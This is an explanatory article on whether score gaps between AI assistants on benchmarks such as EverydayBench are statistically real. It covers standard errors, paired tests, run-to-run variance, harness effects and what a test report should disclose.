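A lead is statistically real if it would probably reappear on new tasks of the same kind. In *EverydayBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 42 of 77 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 38. With another 77 tasks, or a second attempt at the same ones, Astra might have finished ahead.

Two assistants' scores can differ for reasons other than quality. The tasks may happen to suit one assistant. An assistant can also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next by chance. A model grader may mark the same work differently the second time, though this matters little in *EverydayBench*. When Huang and colleagues had one set of 77 results graded five times, the average score stayed between 85.5% and 86.3%.

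The harness, the date and the account can also affect the result. Websites change, and companies update their products without notice. In the *EverydayBench* rerun after 30 days, the agents kept their overall order, but 43 of 342 comparisons on individual tasks came out differently. Two accounts can differ in subscription, location and what the assistant remembers about the user. The usual statistical tests account only for the choice of tasks and chance variation between runs, so a tester has to control or vary these other factors.

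### Four tasks out of 77

The standard error measures how far a score would typically move if the tester drew new tasks. For a pass rate p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Opus's pass rate of 54.5% and Astra's 49.4%, each on 77 tasks, both have a standard error of 5.7 points. To get the standard error of the difference, we square both errors, add them and take the square root, which gives 8.0 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 5.2-point lead, from about −11 to +21 points, a range that includes both a large lead for Opus and a clear lead for Astra.

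Even this interval may be too narrow. The formula assumes a random draw from all everyday tasks, but the researchers wrote these tasks themselves.

But the calculation ignores that both models attempted the same tasks. McNemar's test accounts for this by counting only the tasks that one model passed and the other failed, since the rest favour neither. Suppose Opus passed 10 tasks that Astra failed, and Astra passed 6 that Opus failed. (These counts are invented, but they fit the published totals.) If the two were equally good, each of the 16 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 would occur about 45% of the time. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.45, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

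Opus's four-task lead over Astra isn't convincing, whatever the true counts are. The best case for Opus is that it passed every task Astra passed and four more. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so p would still be 0.125. No lead of fewer than six tasks can reach 0.05 on this test, however many tasks the benchmark has. Opus's lead over GPT-5.5, which passed 17 tasks at high effort, is much more convincing. Even if the two had passed no tasks in common, p would be below 0.01.

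A test that fails to establish a lead doesn't show that the two assistants are equal. If they cost the same, a shopper can reasonably choose the one that passed 42 tasks. But the result is a poor reason to pay much more, or to move years of stored preferences to another company's product.

### How many tasks are enough?

If two assistants have true pass rates near 50% that differ by 5 percentage points, a tester using separate sets of tasks needs about 1,570 tasks per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This figure comes from (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.05², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. *EverydayBench* has about a twentieth as many tasks.

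A real lead is much easier to detect when both assistants are tested on the same tasks. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an approximation for the smallest gap that a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting: 2.80 × √(d/n), where n is the number of tasks and d is the share of them on which the two systems' results differ. With the invented counts above, d is 16/77, so the smallest detectable gap on 77 tasks is about 15 points. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 650 shared tasks.

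*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between models on an older public leaderboard. The unpaired method typically needed more than twice as many questions as the paired one (the median ratio was 2.15). Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size shown. These 11 included every comparison with a gap of 2 points or less and none with a gap of more than 5 points.

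Very large tests can have the same problem. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, has 12,032 questions. Kotawala found that this was too few to separate four of the nine pairs of neighbours among its top ten models. The number rose to six after he adjusted for questions on the same subject, which tend to favour the same model. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart. If every question were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect that gap. But much of the gap came from particular subjects, and with the adjustment the test would have needed 13,621 questions.

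Everyday tasks take a long time to write, so designers reuse a template, a simulated shop or one invented person's inbox. Twenty tasks that depend on the same inbox provide less evidence than twenty unrelated ones about which assistant is better.

Comparing more assistants also makes it more likely that some leads will appear by chance. The 23 configurations in *EverydayBench* form 253 possible pairs. If all 23 were equally good, a 5% threshold could still be expected to produce up to about 13 leads that look real. Someone who picks an interesting gap out of the whole table should therefore demand stronger evidence than someone who chose the comparison in advance. Kotawala applied a standard correction for 40 comparisons, which roughly doubled the number of questions needed.

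### One task in a category of 13

Thirteen of the *EverydayBench* tasks are requests for a document or tool. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 lead this category with 10 tasks passed (76.92%), ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 9 (69.23%). With only 13 tasks, the two decimal places overstate how precise these scores are. If each of the two leaders had failed one more task, all five would have tied.

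GPT-6.1 Sol passed 6 of the 13 tasks, or 46.15%. Astra's lead of almost 31 points is a difference of only four tasks, so the lowest possible p-value is again 0.125. On 13 tasks, a lead must be at least 46 points before it can be significant under McNemar's test.

Some test designers don't rank systems on such small groups of items. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 items per language. At its stricter threshold of 1%, two systems whose results differ on a quarter of the items would have to be 34 points apart to be ranked, so the paper doesn't rank systems within a language. A consumer report could likewise leave assistants unranked within shopping, travel and health, and still describe what went wrong in each category.

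### When the same assistant takes the test twice

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, repeated a test of 500 software repairs ten times for each of 12 configurations to measure how much scores vary by chance. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who tested two versions once each could easily report a 3-point improvement that didn't exist.

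This happened even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Small differences in how servers do the arithmetic can still change that choice, and an early change can alter everything after it. In one pair of runs, a Qwen model produced the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run went straight to one file and put the repair in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and fixed the fault.

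Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. But more runs can't make up for too few tasks. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points on 500 tasks. If results on everyday tasks vary about as much from run to run, it would be about 3.8 points on 77 tasks. Unlimited reruns would remove this variation, but the standard error would fall only from 5.7 points to about 4.2, with the rest due to the choice of tasks.

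An overall score can also be steady while individual results vary. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs of a mid-range model on coding work. The overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point, yet 16 of the 32 items passed in some runs and failed in others. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. An employee waiting for the money would care more about that difference than about a stable average.

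*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest rerun on consumer-style tasks. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 15 retail customer-service tasks from τ-bench twice, with the same harness and settings. It passed 11 the first time (73.3%) and 13 the second (86.7%). Two tasks changed from fail to pass, and the other 13 results stayed the same. A model also played the customer, so differences in either model's replies may have caused the change.

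The researchers also ran three models in each of τ-bench's four harnesses. Changing the harness moved a model's score by up to 26.7 points, or four tasks, and GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one harness but came last in another. Rerunning Sonnet with no changes moved its score by two tasks, so they treat these differences as estimates rather than established findings.

Repeated runs can reveal a lead that doesn't show in the average. In another experiment in the same paper, models had to collect and clean records from an unreliable data service. GPT-5 averaged 0.930 over 50 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored zero, while Haiku's scored 0.787. Haiku could be the better choice for an errand where a total failure would cause serious problems.

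### Why more tasks may not help

Adding tasks does not always resolve an uncertain ranking, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows when it fails. The paper uses generalizability theory to analyse 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. This method divides the variation in results among models, harnesses, tasks and their combinations, as when a model does unusually well in one harness.

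The method then separates signal from noise according to the question being asked. A task that is equally hard for every assistant doesn't affect the ranking. If a model works especially well with one harness, that is noise when comparing models but signal when choosing a finished product, because the customer gets the model and harness together.

The reliability of a model ranking is M / (M + H/h + T/t + R/(h × t)), where h is the number of harnesses in the test and t is the number of tasks. M is the variance between models, H the variance from how well particular models suit particular harnesses, T the variance from how well they suit particular tasks, and R the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means the ranking contains no noise.

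Suppose M and H are both 1, T is 5 and R is 10. With 50 tasks and two harnesses, reliability is 0.59. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because H/h doesn't shrink as tasks are added. Using four harnesses with the original 50 tasks would raise it to 0.71.

In the real data, an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of any benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.10. The extreme case is Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on popular websites, such as finding the cheapest used Audi made before 2015. Its ranking reliability was 0.148, and unlimited tasks would raise it to only 0.153.

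Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two harnesses would agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests everyday browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers. The Online-Mind2Web estimate is too uncertain to show that everyday browsing is especially sensitive to the harness. It rests on two harnesses and 13 models, and its 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.58.

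Rankings of complete systems, meaning particular pairs of model and harness, were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. This is encouraging for tests of finished assistants, but such tests may still be unable to separate the top two, because reliability is high whenever a list contains both very strong and very weak systems. Rankings of closely matched leaders alone would be less reliable on the same tasks.

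If a reviewer gives two assistants 200 errands in one inbox, the result may be a precise comparison for that inbox, but it covers only one person's contacts, habits and stored memories. Giving them 20 errands in each of ten people's inboxes would provide better evidence of how they compare for other customers.

A general ranking is also more reliable when its tasks come from a variety of benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks, instead of taking them all from one, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set cost more than $47,000. This saving is less useful to a shopper who wants help only with groceries, because the ranking also counts tasks like scientific programming.

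### What a test report should state

Readers can judge a lead only if they know how the tester produced it. The appendix to *EverydayBench* is a good model for much of this information, though a test of a consumer app needs more detail about the account. A report should state:

- **The product and version**, including the model if the company discloses it. Huang and colleagues list the version of each agent program and disclose that Claude Code changed from 2.1.305 to 2.1.311 during the Fable runs.
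- **The subscription tier**, or the fact that the tester used a free account, no account or the API.
- **The dates** of both the runs and the grading.
- **The place and language.** Prices, laws and search results differ between countries.
- **The settings**, such as reasoning effort, web search, permissions and time limits. Testers should also name the settings they couldn't control. In *The Double Measurement Confound*, for example, GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 did not accept a fixed temperature.
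- **Memory and connected accounts**: whether they were on, what they contained, and whether the tester reset them between tasks.
- **The number of tasks and of runs per task**, and the treatment of crashes. *EverydayBench* counts one completed run per task. Results for each task should be public, since nobody can do a paired test from two percentages.
- **The grader**, whether a person or a named model, with the pass rule and a measure of how often it agrees with people.
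- **Cost and time per task.** Opus and Fable tied in *EverydayBench*, but Opus's runs cost only 37% as much at API prices. For someone choosing between those two, that difference is more useful than the pass rates.
- **Who paid for the test**, who employs the testers, and whether any company supplied free access or saw the results before publication. Two of the *EverydayBench* researchers work at Google Research, for instance, but none of the 23 configurations used a Google model.
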